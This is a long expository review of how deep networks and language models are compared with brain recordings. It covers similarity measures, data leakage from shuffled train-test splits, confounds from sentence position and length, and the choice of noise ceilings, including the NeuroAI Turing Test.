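### A different measure can change the order

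Measures that allow different amounts of fitting can rank the same networks in opposite orders. In the example above, network P contained both of the neurons' features and 98 others. Compare it with network S, which encodes only size:

| Measure | Network P | Network S |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neural variance that regression explains | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA with the neurons | 0.14 | 0.71 |

P is the better choice for predicting the neurons, and S is more similar to them in overall geometry.

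This happens with real networks as well. Höfling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Soni and colleagues, which found that different measures of similarity rank models inconsistently. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found quite low and sometimes negative correlations between models' scores for predicting neural activity and their scores for predicting human behavior, so the network that best predicts neurons may be a poor model of what people do.

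Fitting can also change whether networks appear to match the brain. Storrs and colleagues found that all nine of their networks explained the geometry of human IT well after training and after fitting weights for each network's principal components. In contrast, *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans and found that the networks did not fully capture how higher visual areas represent real objects. Architecture, training and recurrent processing made little difference. The two studies used different images, so fitting may not be the only reason they disagree.

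The measures sometimes agree. In Höfling and colleagues' comparison of 47 models, V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on video, ranked first under both regression and RSA. Such agreement is more convincing when the measures work differently. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-subtraction step, so a network that does well on both has not passed two independent tests.

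The right measure depends on the question. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes the choice of measure as a commitment to what matters in the two systems. In *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024) say that a good method should predict neural responses accurately and distinguish the brain area under study from other systems. Ordinary regression predicts responses well, but Han and colleagues' results show that it can be poor at distinguishing between systems.

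A stricter map might improve specificity, but matching each unit to one neuron would be too strict, because individual neurons differ even between animals of the same species. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore looks for the strictest kind of map that can still predict one animal's responses from another's. This seems a sensible way to limit the map's flexibility, because the limit is based on how much real brains differ rather than on what is convenient to compute.

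### Prediction as a goal in itself

Many researchers use encoding models without claiming that a network works like the brain. Han and colleagues accept that accurate prediction is valuable for some applications, and Höfling and colleagues distinguish models that serve as tools from models that explain the brain's computations. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* is a good example of using models as tools. Several of its networks predicted the responses of areas specialized for faces, bodies and places with scores above 0.8. Researchers can run such a model on far more images than they could show to a person in a scanner to find images without a face that should still activate the face area.

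For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether two equally accurate networks are alike. But accuracy on natural images does not guarantee success at every practical task. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that networks with high predictive accuracy varied greatly in how well they could generate images that control a neuron's activity.

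Defenders of encoding models can also argue that it is a discovery if many networks contain features that predict the brain. Nobody designed most of these networks to resemble a brain, and trained networks predict the later visual areas better than untrained ones do. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, add that the parts of a network most similar to the brain are those it shares with other networks. Comparing many networks can show which properties matter for predicting the brain. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* found that networks generally predicted neurons better if they encoded different aspects of a scene, such as an object's identity and its position, in separate directions.

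This argument is a good defense of the limited claim that a linear map can predict much of the recorded activity from the representations of many trained networks. It does not show that the rest of those representations are similar, or that the networks compute the shared part in the same way.

Accurate prediction also doesn't show why a model's features predict the brain. Some language models, which learn only from text, can predict the brain activity that images evoke in people, so some researchers have suggested that language shapes the human visual cortex. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found that language models also accurately predict visual responses in monkeys, which do not have human language. The models' success in people therefore isn't evidence for an effect of language unless something else explains their success in monkeys.

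Two networks with equal but moderate brain scores can make unrelated predictions of a neuron's activity. Researchers could check whether the networks capture the same part of that activity by correlating their predictions with each other. This takes almost no extra work, because an encoding study already produces both sets of predictions. Even a correlation near 1 could come from different features that vary together across the images.

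## Can features of the experiment explain why language models predict the brain?

The best-known evidence that language models and brains have converged comes from encoding models like those used for vision, but with people reading or listening to text. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with brain recordings and found that models better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. On two of the three datasets, the best model came close to the estimated ceiling. Later work traced much of this result to how the researchers divided the data and to simple properties of the text, such as sentence length.

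### The 2021 result

The 43 models ranged from GloVe, which represents a word by the same list of numbers in every context, to transformers such as GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The brain data came from three earlier experiments:

| Dataset | What people did | Recording | People | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | Brain scans | 10 | 627 sentences |
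| Fedorenko | Read separate sentences, one word at a time | Electrodes on the brain | 5 | 416 words |
| Blank | Listened to stories | Brain scans | 5 | 1,317 scans |

For each layer, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression on 80% of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20%. They divided the correlation between predicted and actual responses by the ceiling and reported the best layer's score. GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on the Pereira and Fedorenko data and 32% on the Blank data. The ceilings were low, so a score of 100% on the Pereira data meant a raw correlation of about 0.32, or roughly 10% of the variance in the responses.

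Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on a collection of other language tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate significantly with the brain score. Better next-word predictors were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Even with random weights, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which suggested that the transformer design itself suits language.

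Schrimpf and colleagues took these findings as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction, as the models are. They wrote that AI research appeared to be "rapidly converging on architectures that might capture key aspects of language processing". On this reading, engineers trying only to improve text prediction had arrived at something like the brain's own solution. The idea is still current. A 2026 conference paper listed by MCML, a German center for machine learning, compares 14 language models with brain scans and concludes that better performance moves models toward "brain-like hierarchies".

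### How a random split leaks the answer

A brain score is supposed to measure how well a model predicts responses to new stimuli, but a held-out sentence may have been read within seconds of a sentence in the training data. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so two sentences read a few seconds apart tend to evoke similar responses regardless of their content.

Suppose someone reads three passages of four sentences each, and one voxel responds as follows:

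| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Passage 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Passage 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In a shuffled split, single sentences go into the test set at random. Say these are the second sentence of passage 1, the third of passage 2 and the second of passage 3, with responses of 3, 8 and 4. A model that knows only when each sentence occurred can average the responses to the sentences just before and after it, which are all in the training set. Its predictions are 3, 8.5 and 4.5. To score them, compare the squared errors with those of a model that always predicts the training average ȳ, which here is 5:

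$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}=1-\frac{0.5}{14}\approx 0.96$$

The time-only model seems to explain 96% of the variance without any information about the words.

In a contiguous split, a whole passage goes into the test set. If that passage is passage 2, the time-only model has no neighboring sentences to copy. Its best prediction for all four sentences is the training average, which is now 3.5, and R² is 0.

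A language model can benefit from the same shortcut. It processes each sentence together with the earlier sentences of the passage, so its activations for sentences in the same passage tend to be similar. The regression can use this similarity to identify the passage and predict the brain's typical response to it.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in the data that Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) had split by shuffling. They built a time-only model by giving each sentence its own column and then blurring the values within each passage. The second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in that passage's columns, and 0 in every other column. With shuffled splits, this model predicted the Pereira responses better than GPT-2 XL did, and its R² on the Blank data was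 about 100 times as large as GPT-2 XL's.

The same group extended the work in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), which began as a 2025 preprint titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. With shuffled splits, the time-only model accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the Pereira data, over half in the Fedorenko data and nearly all in the Blank data. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the time-only model necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed above zero.

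Some of what the time-only model captured is probably linguistic, because sentences in one passage share a topic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that these datasets can't separate linguistic effects from slow drift. Their result therefore shows that a shuffled split can't distinguish a model of language from one that only marks which sentences belong together, but it doesn't show that over 80% of GPT-2 XL's original success came from slow drift.

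The leak also changed which layers looked most like the brain. On the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, but its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Feghhi and colleagues found correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the two sets of layer scores in the dataset's two experiments. A researcher who used the shuffled scores to decide which layers correspond to human language processing would have chosen the wrong ones.

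### Position, length and single words

Holding out whole passages removes the leak, but simple features of the text can still predict brain activity. In the Fedorenko data, every sentence has eight words, and activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last. A model given only each word's position can therefore predict some of the response to a new sentence.

Researchers use variance partitioning to measure how much a language model adds to such features. They fit one regression with the simple features A, one with the language model's activations B, and one with both, and compare the variance each explains on held-out data:

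$$\text{unique to }B=R^2_{A+B}-R^2_A,\qquad \text{shared}=R^2_A+R^2_B-R^2_{A+B}$$

Suppose the simple features explain 8% of the variance, the language model explains 10%, and the two together explain 11%. Then 3% is unique to the language model, 1% is unique to the simple features, and 7% is shared, so the simple features account for 70% of what the language model explains.

Ridge regression can distort this comparison because it penalizes large weights, so one sentence-length feature may have little influence next to 1,600 features from GPT-2 XL. To prevent this, Feghhi and colleagues gave each group of features its own penalty. They then added groups in order of complexity and calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in the Pereira data the features accounted for. All the figures come from contiguous splits.

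| Features included | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + one fixed vector per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-2 XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two experiments, before any adjustment for noise. Most of that variance could be explained without a model that combines words into sentences.

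Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three datasets, using position and word rate (the number of words in each sentence or scan). Together with GloVe, these features accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the Pereira data. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the Fedorenko data and nearly 100% in the Blank data, where much of the predictable signal was a change at the start of each story. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions for about 3.4% of voxels in the Pereira data, 4.7% of electrodes in the Fedorenko data and none of the 60 brain regions in the Blank data. Three other language models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family, gave similar results.

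The simple features also explain why untrained models succeed. GPT-2 adds a distinct vector for each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations. The activations can also reflect sentence length, because the first layer's activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. If researchers sum the activations over a sentence's words, the average total grows with the number of words. With contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset, so its scores are not evidence that the transformer design is especially brain-like.

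Variance partitioning can't show why two predictors explain the same variance. Electrode activity may rise through a sentence because the reader is building up its meaning, in which case position is a proxy for something linguistic. Hadidi and colleagues accept this possibility for the Pereira and Fedorenko data. Their controls show that these datasets can't be used to distinguish the explanations. They don't show whether the language model's features are the right ones.

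### Next-word prediction under contiguous splits

The main 2021 claim was about differences between models, so a leak that raised all scores equally would not have affected it. Hadidi and colleagues therefore recalculated how the published measures of next-word prediction skill related to brain scores for 36 of the original models.

With contiguous splits, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain score was significant only when the analysis included GloVe and a similar model that ignores context. These two models did poorly on both measures. Among the 34 models that use context, better next-word predictors did not have significantly higher brain scores on any dataset, when each model used its best method of extracting activations. On a graph, two points at the bottom left and a round cloud of 34 points at the top right produce a positive overall correlation, even though there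 is no trend within the cloud.

Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that models that scored high on one dataset tended to score high on the others. With contiguous splits and without the two context-free models, this held in only one of nine comparisons that used the same extraction method for every model.

The method of extracting activations from the models also affected the results. In the Pereira data, each brain response covers a whole sentence, but a language model produces activations for every word or part of a word. Schrimpf and colleagues had used the activations at the last token, which was always a period. This put models that process text in both directions at a disadvantage against those that process it only from left to right. With the last-token method, the left-to-right transformers were significantly better in 51% of comparisons. Averaging or summing the activations over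 the sentence reduced this to under 10%.

These conclusions apply to three small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 language studies that used other brain data, and only one had shuffled its splits. They describe the evidence from other datasets as mixed but mostly positive, since studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores.

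### Why prediction skill can track brain scores without a shared objective

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used better data and still found that brain scores correlate with how well a representation predicts the next word, but they rejected the usual interpretation. Each participant listened to about five hours of stories, and the researchers tested the encoding models on a separate story. The correlation was 0.847 across 97 representations from language models, translation systems, word vectors and programs that label parts of speech and names.

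They then measured how useful each representation was in general. For each one, they trained a small network to compress GloVe word vectors into the 20 numbers that best predicted that representation, and tested how well those numbers predicted the other representations. This measure of generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864, slightly but not significantly higher than the correlation for next-word prediction.

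As a deliberately absurd comparison, each representation was also scored on how well it predicted the activations of an English-to-German translation system. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with brain scores, but none of the participants spoke fluent German, and nobody would conclude that English speakers understand stories by translating them into German.

A common cause would explain all three correlations. Suppose some representations contain a wider range of useful information about language than others, and this richness correlates at 0.92 with both next-word prediction and brain scores. Next-word prediction and brain scores would then correlate at about 0.85 (0.92 × 0.92), even with no other connection between them. Training a model to predict words may be one of many ways to discover features that the brain also uses.

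Antonello and Huth looked for more direct evidence inside GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Next-word prediction improves almost steadily up to the last layer, but the brain score peaks at the ninth. They used variance partitioning to test whether the last layer still captures a prediction signal in some part of the brain that the ninth misses. The last layer explained no significant variance beyond what the ninth explained.

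The brain might instead predict ideas or longer stretches of meaning, which GPT-2's last layer wouldn't necessarily represent well. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask its defenders to say what result would count against it. They also acknowledge that brain scans may be too slow to detect word-by-word prediction. They argue that encoding models don't support the theory, but they don't claim that the brain makes no predictions.

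In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analyzed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They found that a language model predicted the brain responses better when they added representations of words that the listener had not yet heard. The improvement may show that the brain anticipates those words, but it could also arise because neighboring words carry information about each other. If a story contains the phrase "peanut butter", the representation of "butter" helps to identify the word before it, so it can help predict the response to "peanut" even if the brain doesn't anticipate "butter".

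Schönmann and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in a related test. If a word can be used to predict brain activity recorded before the word begins, the test counts this as a sign of prediction. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on their work, Antonello (2026) explains that they applied the test to two systems that make no predictions, and both passed. A common correction, which uses regression to remove the information that nearby words share, did not solve the problem.

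### The alignment that remains

Much of the original result survives stricter tests. GPT-2 XL still predicts responses to entirely new passages. In all three datasets, models that use context outperform fixed word vectors when Hadidi and colleagues compare them directly. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL also scored significantly higher across participants than position, word rate and GloVe combined, under two of the three extraction methods. Its advantage may be larger than these small datasets show, because a regression with thousands of features overfits more easily than one with a few.

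Adding word vectors also produced the largest step in the Pereira table, and word vectors are not a trivial feature like sentence length. If language models and brains both represent what individual words mean, they share something important, though far less than a common method of understanding sentences.

Later studies support this narrower claim. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain areas in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. However, neither the predictability of words nor the dimension of the activations reproduced how brain scores changed from layer to layer. The study concludes that the alignment is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared mechanisms.

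*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correspondence between language models and the brain persists after researchers reduce the number of dimensions, and that it appears only in models trained on human language. High dimension, which regression can exploit in vision models, therefore doesn't seem to explain all of it. But the study also found large differences between scores with and without positional information, so position could still explain part of the correspondence.

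Current experiments often avoid the original leak. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, trains its encoding models on nine stories and tests them on another. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) returns to the 2021 datasets and keeps each passage or story entirely in either the training or the test set. It compares models trained on simple stories, models trained on computer code and models with random weights, and averages over all 12 layers instead of picking the best one. It attributes the brain-like geometry to training on natural language. The models with random weights are a useful control here because they also have access to position and length.

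*From Language to Cognition* (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. Brain scores tracked the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. According to a shorter account of the work, AlKhamissi (2025), brain scores rose with next-word prediction over roughly the first 2 billion tokens, but the relationship weakened as training continued to about 300 billion. That relationship should have continued if models were steadily converging on the brain's way of processing language. The study also found that larger models were not reliably better once it controlled for the number of features, and that scores on its benchmarks remained below their ceilings.

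Perhaps the best evidence that alignment with the brain matters comes from changing it deliberately. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model the same text. These models became worse at language tasks, especially ones that depend on meaning and grammar. The study concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence.

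This evidence is stronger than a correlation between brain scores and performance, because the researchers changed the alignment and then measured the effect. But it is still consistent with Antonello and Huth's explanation. If brain responses reflect word meaning and grammar, training a model to predict those responses badly may remove its information about meaning and grammar. Its performance would then suffer whether or not the brain uses that information the way the model does.

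## What should count as a perfect score?

GPT-2 XL scored nearly 100% on one of the language datasets, but that score was relative to a ceiling of only about 0.32. Researchers estimate ceilings in several ways, and the same model can score nearly 100% with one method and about 50% with another.

### Why researchers divide by a ceiling

A noise ceiling accounts for the part of a brain's response that changes from one viewing to the next. In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) explain that comparing a score with this ceiling shows how good the predictions are given the quality of the data. Laboratories can then compare results from different datasets.

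Their ceiling allows only for noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. A correct model fitted to a few hundred images would still fall short of it, because the regression would estimate the weights imprecisely. A score of 80% can therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the experiment collected too little training data.

The most direct ceiling is repeat reliability, which compares a person's responses to the same stimuli on different occasions. If two viewings have a correlation of r, a perfect prediction has a correlation of √r with either one. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains the square root: a comparison of two viewings contains noise on both sides, but a comparison of a perfect prediction with one viewing contains it on one side only. Averaging the viewings reduces the noise and raises the ceiling. For the average of two viewings it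 is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

*TRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts brain responses to movies, and it uses this formula with two films that each participant watched twice. The model's average score was 0.54 of the ceiling, which the paper describes as 54% of the explainable variance. But explained variance is the square of a correlation, so the share is closer to 30%.

The other common ceilings measure how well a person's responses can be predicted from either another person's responses or the average of everyone else's. Researchers usually need a regression for this, because voxels in one brain have no exact counterparts in another. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* gives this as one reason researchers tend to average repeats within a person but keep different people's data separate.

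### An example with a shared signal

Suppose ten people watch the same videos. Each person's response in some brain area is a signal s that all ten share, plus a private part e that is unrelated to anyone else's. Both parts have a variance of 1, so each response has a variance of 2. The correlation between two people is the shared variance divided by the total:

$$\mathrm{corr}(s+e_1,\;s+e_2)=\frac{1}{2}=0.50$$

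Averaging nine people shrinks the variance of their private parts to 1/9. The correlation between this average and the tenth person is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\tfrac{1}{9})\cdot 2}}\approx 0.67$$

A perfect model of the shared signal has no private part at all, so its correlation with each person is 1/√2, or 0.71.

A model that captures exactly half of the shared variance and nothing else would correlate at 0.50 with each person. The table shows this score and the perfect model's score as a share of each ceiling.

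| Ceiling | Value | Half-signal model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person predicts another | 0.50 | 100% | 141% |
| Nine others predict the tenth | 0.67 | 75% | 105% |
| True limit for the shared signal | 0.71 | 71% | 100% |

A model that misses half of what people have in common thus gets a perfect score against the pairwise ceiling. It does as well as another person because that person has the whole shared signal plus an equal amount of unrelated variation, while the model has no unrelated variation. If researchers report explained variance instead of correlations, the model's three percentages are 100%, 56% and 50%.

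Many RSA studies estimate an upper and a lower bound on the true limit. In *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, the upper bound compares each person with the group average, and the lower bound removes that person from the average first. The upper bound is slightly too high because each person's own data are part of the average. In the example, the bounds are 0.74 and 0.67.

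The choice also matters outside neuroscience. For example, Koepke and colleagues used agreement between two vision models as the ceiling for agreement between vision and language models.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like when it differs from brains no more than brains differ from each other. This extends Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behavior can pass for a person's to include internal activity as well.

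Researchers choose a measure, such as RSA or regression. They calculate the distance between every pair of brains and between the model and every brain, then test whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly and the model-to-brain distances aren't systematically larger than the brain-to-brain distances.

The main argument for the rule is that the field has not agreed on what counts as success for a model. Benchmarks rank models against each other, and papers often report the agreement between brains only in a supplement. When Feather and colleagues include it, they find that models have little room left to improve on some well-known benchmarks. On a standard set of recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals. They conclude that researchers should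 build harder benchmarks instead of pursuing small gains on this one. In other brain areas, including the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, the best models still fall far short of the agreement between animals.

A second argument is that we should use other brains to decide what to expect of a model. Malhotra and Bowers criticized models of inferior temporal cortex because much of their success came from image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that neurons in this area also encode properties unrelated to an object's category, so a model that ignored them would match the area less well.

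The statistical rule is easier to satisfy with less data, however, because a difference is harder to detect. With three animals, there are three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. Even if all three model distances are larger, a standard two-sided rank test gives p = 0.10, so the test can't reject any model at the 5% level. Only the second condition, that the model's distances aren't systematically larger, could then rule a model out.

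### Is the private part noise?

Feather and colleagues know that noise lowers the agreement between brains, and they require a correction for it. They split each animal's repeated trials into two halves and divide the agreement between animals by how well each animal agrees with itself. For animals A and B, with halves 1 and 2, the simplest form is

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(A_1,B_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{corr}(A_1,A_2)\;\mathrm{corr}(B_1,B_2)}}$$

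Whether this justifies using the pairwise ceiling depends on whether the private part in the example is measurement noise, which changes at every viewing, or a stable difference between people.

| | Private part is measurement noise | Private part is a stable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two viewings | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two people, corrected | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half-signal model, corrected | 0.71 | 0.50 |

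If the private part is noise, the correction works and the half-signal model clearly fails. But the correction changes nothing if people really differ, and the model passes. Real data contain both noise and real differences between people.

The correction also becomes unstable when data are scarce. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (Chung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of whisker touch with recordings from 11 mice and concluded that the best models were "robustly passing" the test. The average corrected RSA score between mice was only 0.18, so a model could pass with a very low score. The highest score for a pair of mice was 1.16, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. The experiment had six stimuli, which give RSA only 15 distances to compare. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the small range of stimuli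 could explain the low agreement between animals.

Feather and colleagues treat cases like this as a fault of the dataset and recommend measuring how agreement between animals changes as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repeats. If agreement keeps rising, the ceiling is too low and the experiment needs more data. If it levels off, the remaining gap reflects real differences between individuals. This is good advice, but until someone has done the check, we can learn little from a pass.

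### Maps that work between animals

A ceiling also depends on the kind of map researchers allow between brains. Pairing single neurons gives a low ceiling, which a model can reach even if it matches the brain poorly. Very flexible maps can make different brain areas look alike.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes taking the strictest kind of map that still works between animals and using it between the model and the brain, in both directions. The reasoning is that a model has to represent a population of brains, and brains vary. The number of neurons in the human neocortex, for instance, can differ by a factor of two between people. A model that belongs in the population should map to its members the way they map to each other.

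The researchers first tried this on copies of a network that models mouse vision, trained from different random starts. The copies' signals were almost linearly related just before each layer's activation function, the step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. The activation function made the relationship nonlinear, and the next layer's weights made it almost linear again. Linear regression therefore predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, which might suggest that the copies had learned different things despite this similarity.

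They therefore designed a map that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map, and reapplies the function. It predicted the other copy much better than plain regression did and also distinguished layers better. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns predicted hardly any better and blurred the differences between layers. Using plain regression to set the ceiling would have made near-identical networks look like only moderate matches.

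In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this map also gave the best predictions between animals. With human brain scans, ordinary ridge regression did best, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. Matching single units gave poor predictions in all three populations and was also worse than regression at separating brain areas. A method that can't match the same area across two brains provides weak evidence that two areas differ, even though strict maps had seemed the natural way to distinguish systems.

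Mapping in both directions also changed a comparison of vision models. One family, called TDANNs, places units with similar responses near each other, as the cortex does. Regression from models to human brains hardly separated TDANNs from models without such a layout, while regression from brains to models strongly favored the TDANNs. The researchers tested only a handful of map classes, so the strictest adequate map may be one that nobody has tried. They also leave open how much the limited sampling of neurons affects regression from brains to models, a problem that complicates Muzellec and Kar's results too.

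### Forty-seven models and ten people

Höfling and colleagues applied a brain-to-brain ceiling to 47 vision models. They used scans of ten people watching three-second videos and divided the visual cortex into 19 regions. Each of the 102 test videos appeared ten times, and they averaged the repeats. They calculated a lower ceiling from 50 pairs of people and an upper ceiling by using the average of nine people to predict the tenth.

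In linear prediction, the paper's tables show that the best model's average score was at least 100% of the pairwise ceiling in 13 of the 19 regions. The highest was 133%, for a version of CLIP in LO1, a region on the side of the visual cortex. VGGT, a model trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes, scored 127% there although it explained only 30% of the variance. In FST, a region that responds to motion, no model scored above 79%. With RSA, no model reached the pairwise ceiling in any region.

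Höfling and colleagues also resampled the ten people many times to get a 95% confidence interval for the best model's average, and counted any model whose average fell inside it as equally good. Most regions had several such models. The top models included CLIP, VGGT and V-JEPA 2, which differ in architecture, training data and goal.

This rule may be too generous. Suppose one model scores 0.01 higher than another in every person, but scores range from 0.1 to 0.4 across people because some lay stiller in the scanner. The interval will be wide enough to include both models, even though the first always scores higher. Comparing the models within each person would detect the difference. Still, a gap that small would be weak evidence that the first model works more like a brain.

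### Patterns across brain regions

To separate models that tie, Höfling and colleagues compare each one with 19 regions across the whole visual cortex instead of one region. They take one person's activity in a region such as V1 and measure how well it matches another person's activity in each of the 19 regions. These 19 scores form V1's alignment pattern. For a model, they take the layer that best matches V1 and compare it with the same regions. The model's final score is the correlation between its pattern and the average human pattern.

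With three regions, the calculation might look like this:

| Source | Match to V1 | Match to V4 | Match to a face region | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.50 |

Both models match V1 equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. But V1 responds to simple features such as edges, so a good model of it shouldn't match a face region even better, as Model B does. Model B is probably a large collection of features from which a regression can predict almost anything.

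The human patterns were consistent across people. Under RSA, the average correlation between one person's pattern and the others' ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 across regions. For six regions, the patterns also resembled the physical wiring between areas, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict.

Every model fell short of this agreement between people. The models with the best ordinary scores often didn't have the best patterns, and V-JEPA 2, which had ranked first overall, did poorly in most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both tests left far fewer candidates. Using both tests seems better than using a single score, since it relies on the same recordings and penalizes models that score well by containing a wide mix of features, but it doesn't show which features a model lacks. People watching a video may also move their eyes and shift their attention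 at the same moments, which could make their brain responses similar in ways no model of the image could reproduce.

Höfling and colleagues use normalization, though they are unsure about it. Dividing by the pairwise ceiling spread the models' scores further apart, but they doubt that the added spread means much when so much variance remains unexplained. They suggest that the upper ceiling, which is substantially higher and less affected by noise in individual recordings, may be a better target.

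Their tables contain another reason for caution. In region V6, a weak model trained to estimate camera motion explained an average of 1% of the variance, but its normalized score was −28%, even though dividing by a positive ceiling shouldn't change the sign. This probably happened because some people had ceilings close to zero. If two people have scores of 0.04 and −0.02 and ceilings of 0.20 and 0.02, the average score is 0.01, but the average of the two ratios is −0.40. Leaving out unreliable recordings, or averaging before dividing, would avoid this.

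### Replacing the ceiling with a profile

Nakamura and colleagues use other people as a reference in a more detailed way. To find the recurring response patterns on which they compared trained and untrained networks, they split a person's repeated viewings into halves, predict one half from the other, and keep the patterns that these predictions reliably recover. Each pattern j gets a weight ωⱼ that reflects how consistently it recurs. They then predict the same person's responses from a model or from another person, and calculate how much of each pattern lies within the range of responses that the predictions can produce. If cⱼ is that share, the coverage of the first k patterns is

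$$\mathrm{coverage}(k)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j}$$

For example, if three patterns have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model covers 100% of the first, 80% of the second and 20% of the third, its coverage is 0.86. Plotting coverage for each k gives a recovery profile.

Other people's brains covered an average of 0.959 of the first pattern and 0.868 of the first ten. A model can therefore be compared with a curve instead of a single number. In the shared-signal example, the half-signal model and a second person both score 0.50. If the signal consisted of several patterns across many voxels, a profile could distinguish the two, because the second person's recordings would contain all the patterns with some noise, while the model would contain only some of the patterns.

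Training raised coverage by an average of 0.137 across all the networks for the first pattern, and by 0.178 to 0.189 when the researchers included two to ten patterns. So training helped most with the patterns beyond the strongest one. The strongest pattern supplies much of the accuracy, and untrained networks partly recover it. Coverage measures whether a prediction can contain a pattern, but not how accurately it predicts that pattern for a new image. Nakamura and colleagues call the human profiles "empirical human references" and don't offer them as a definition of being brain-like.

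### If brains differ, why should they be the standard?

When a ceiling is based on agreement between people's brains, it is lower where their responses differ more, and a model can reach it more easily. *MindAligner* (2025), a study of how to transfer brain decoders from one person to another, found that people differed less in early visual areas than in higher ones, such as those that respond to faces and places. It attributes this to factors such as familiarity, attention and personal experience. A score of 100% in a face area may therefore be weaker evidence of shared representations than 80% in V1.

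The right standard depends on what the model is for. Someone building a brain implant for one patient wants to predict that patient's responses, including the unusual ones, and should use repeat reliability. Feather and colleagues accept that matching the individual may matter more in this case. A researcher who wants to know how human vision works in general has good reason to leave out whatever is peculiar to one person, since a result that doesn't recur in other brains may be an accident.

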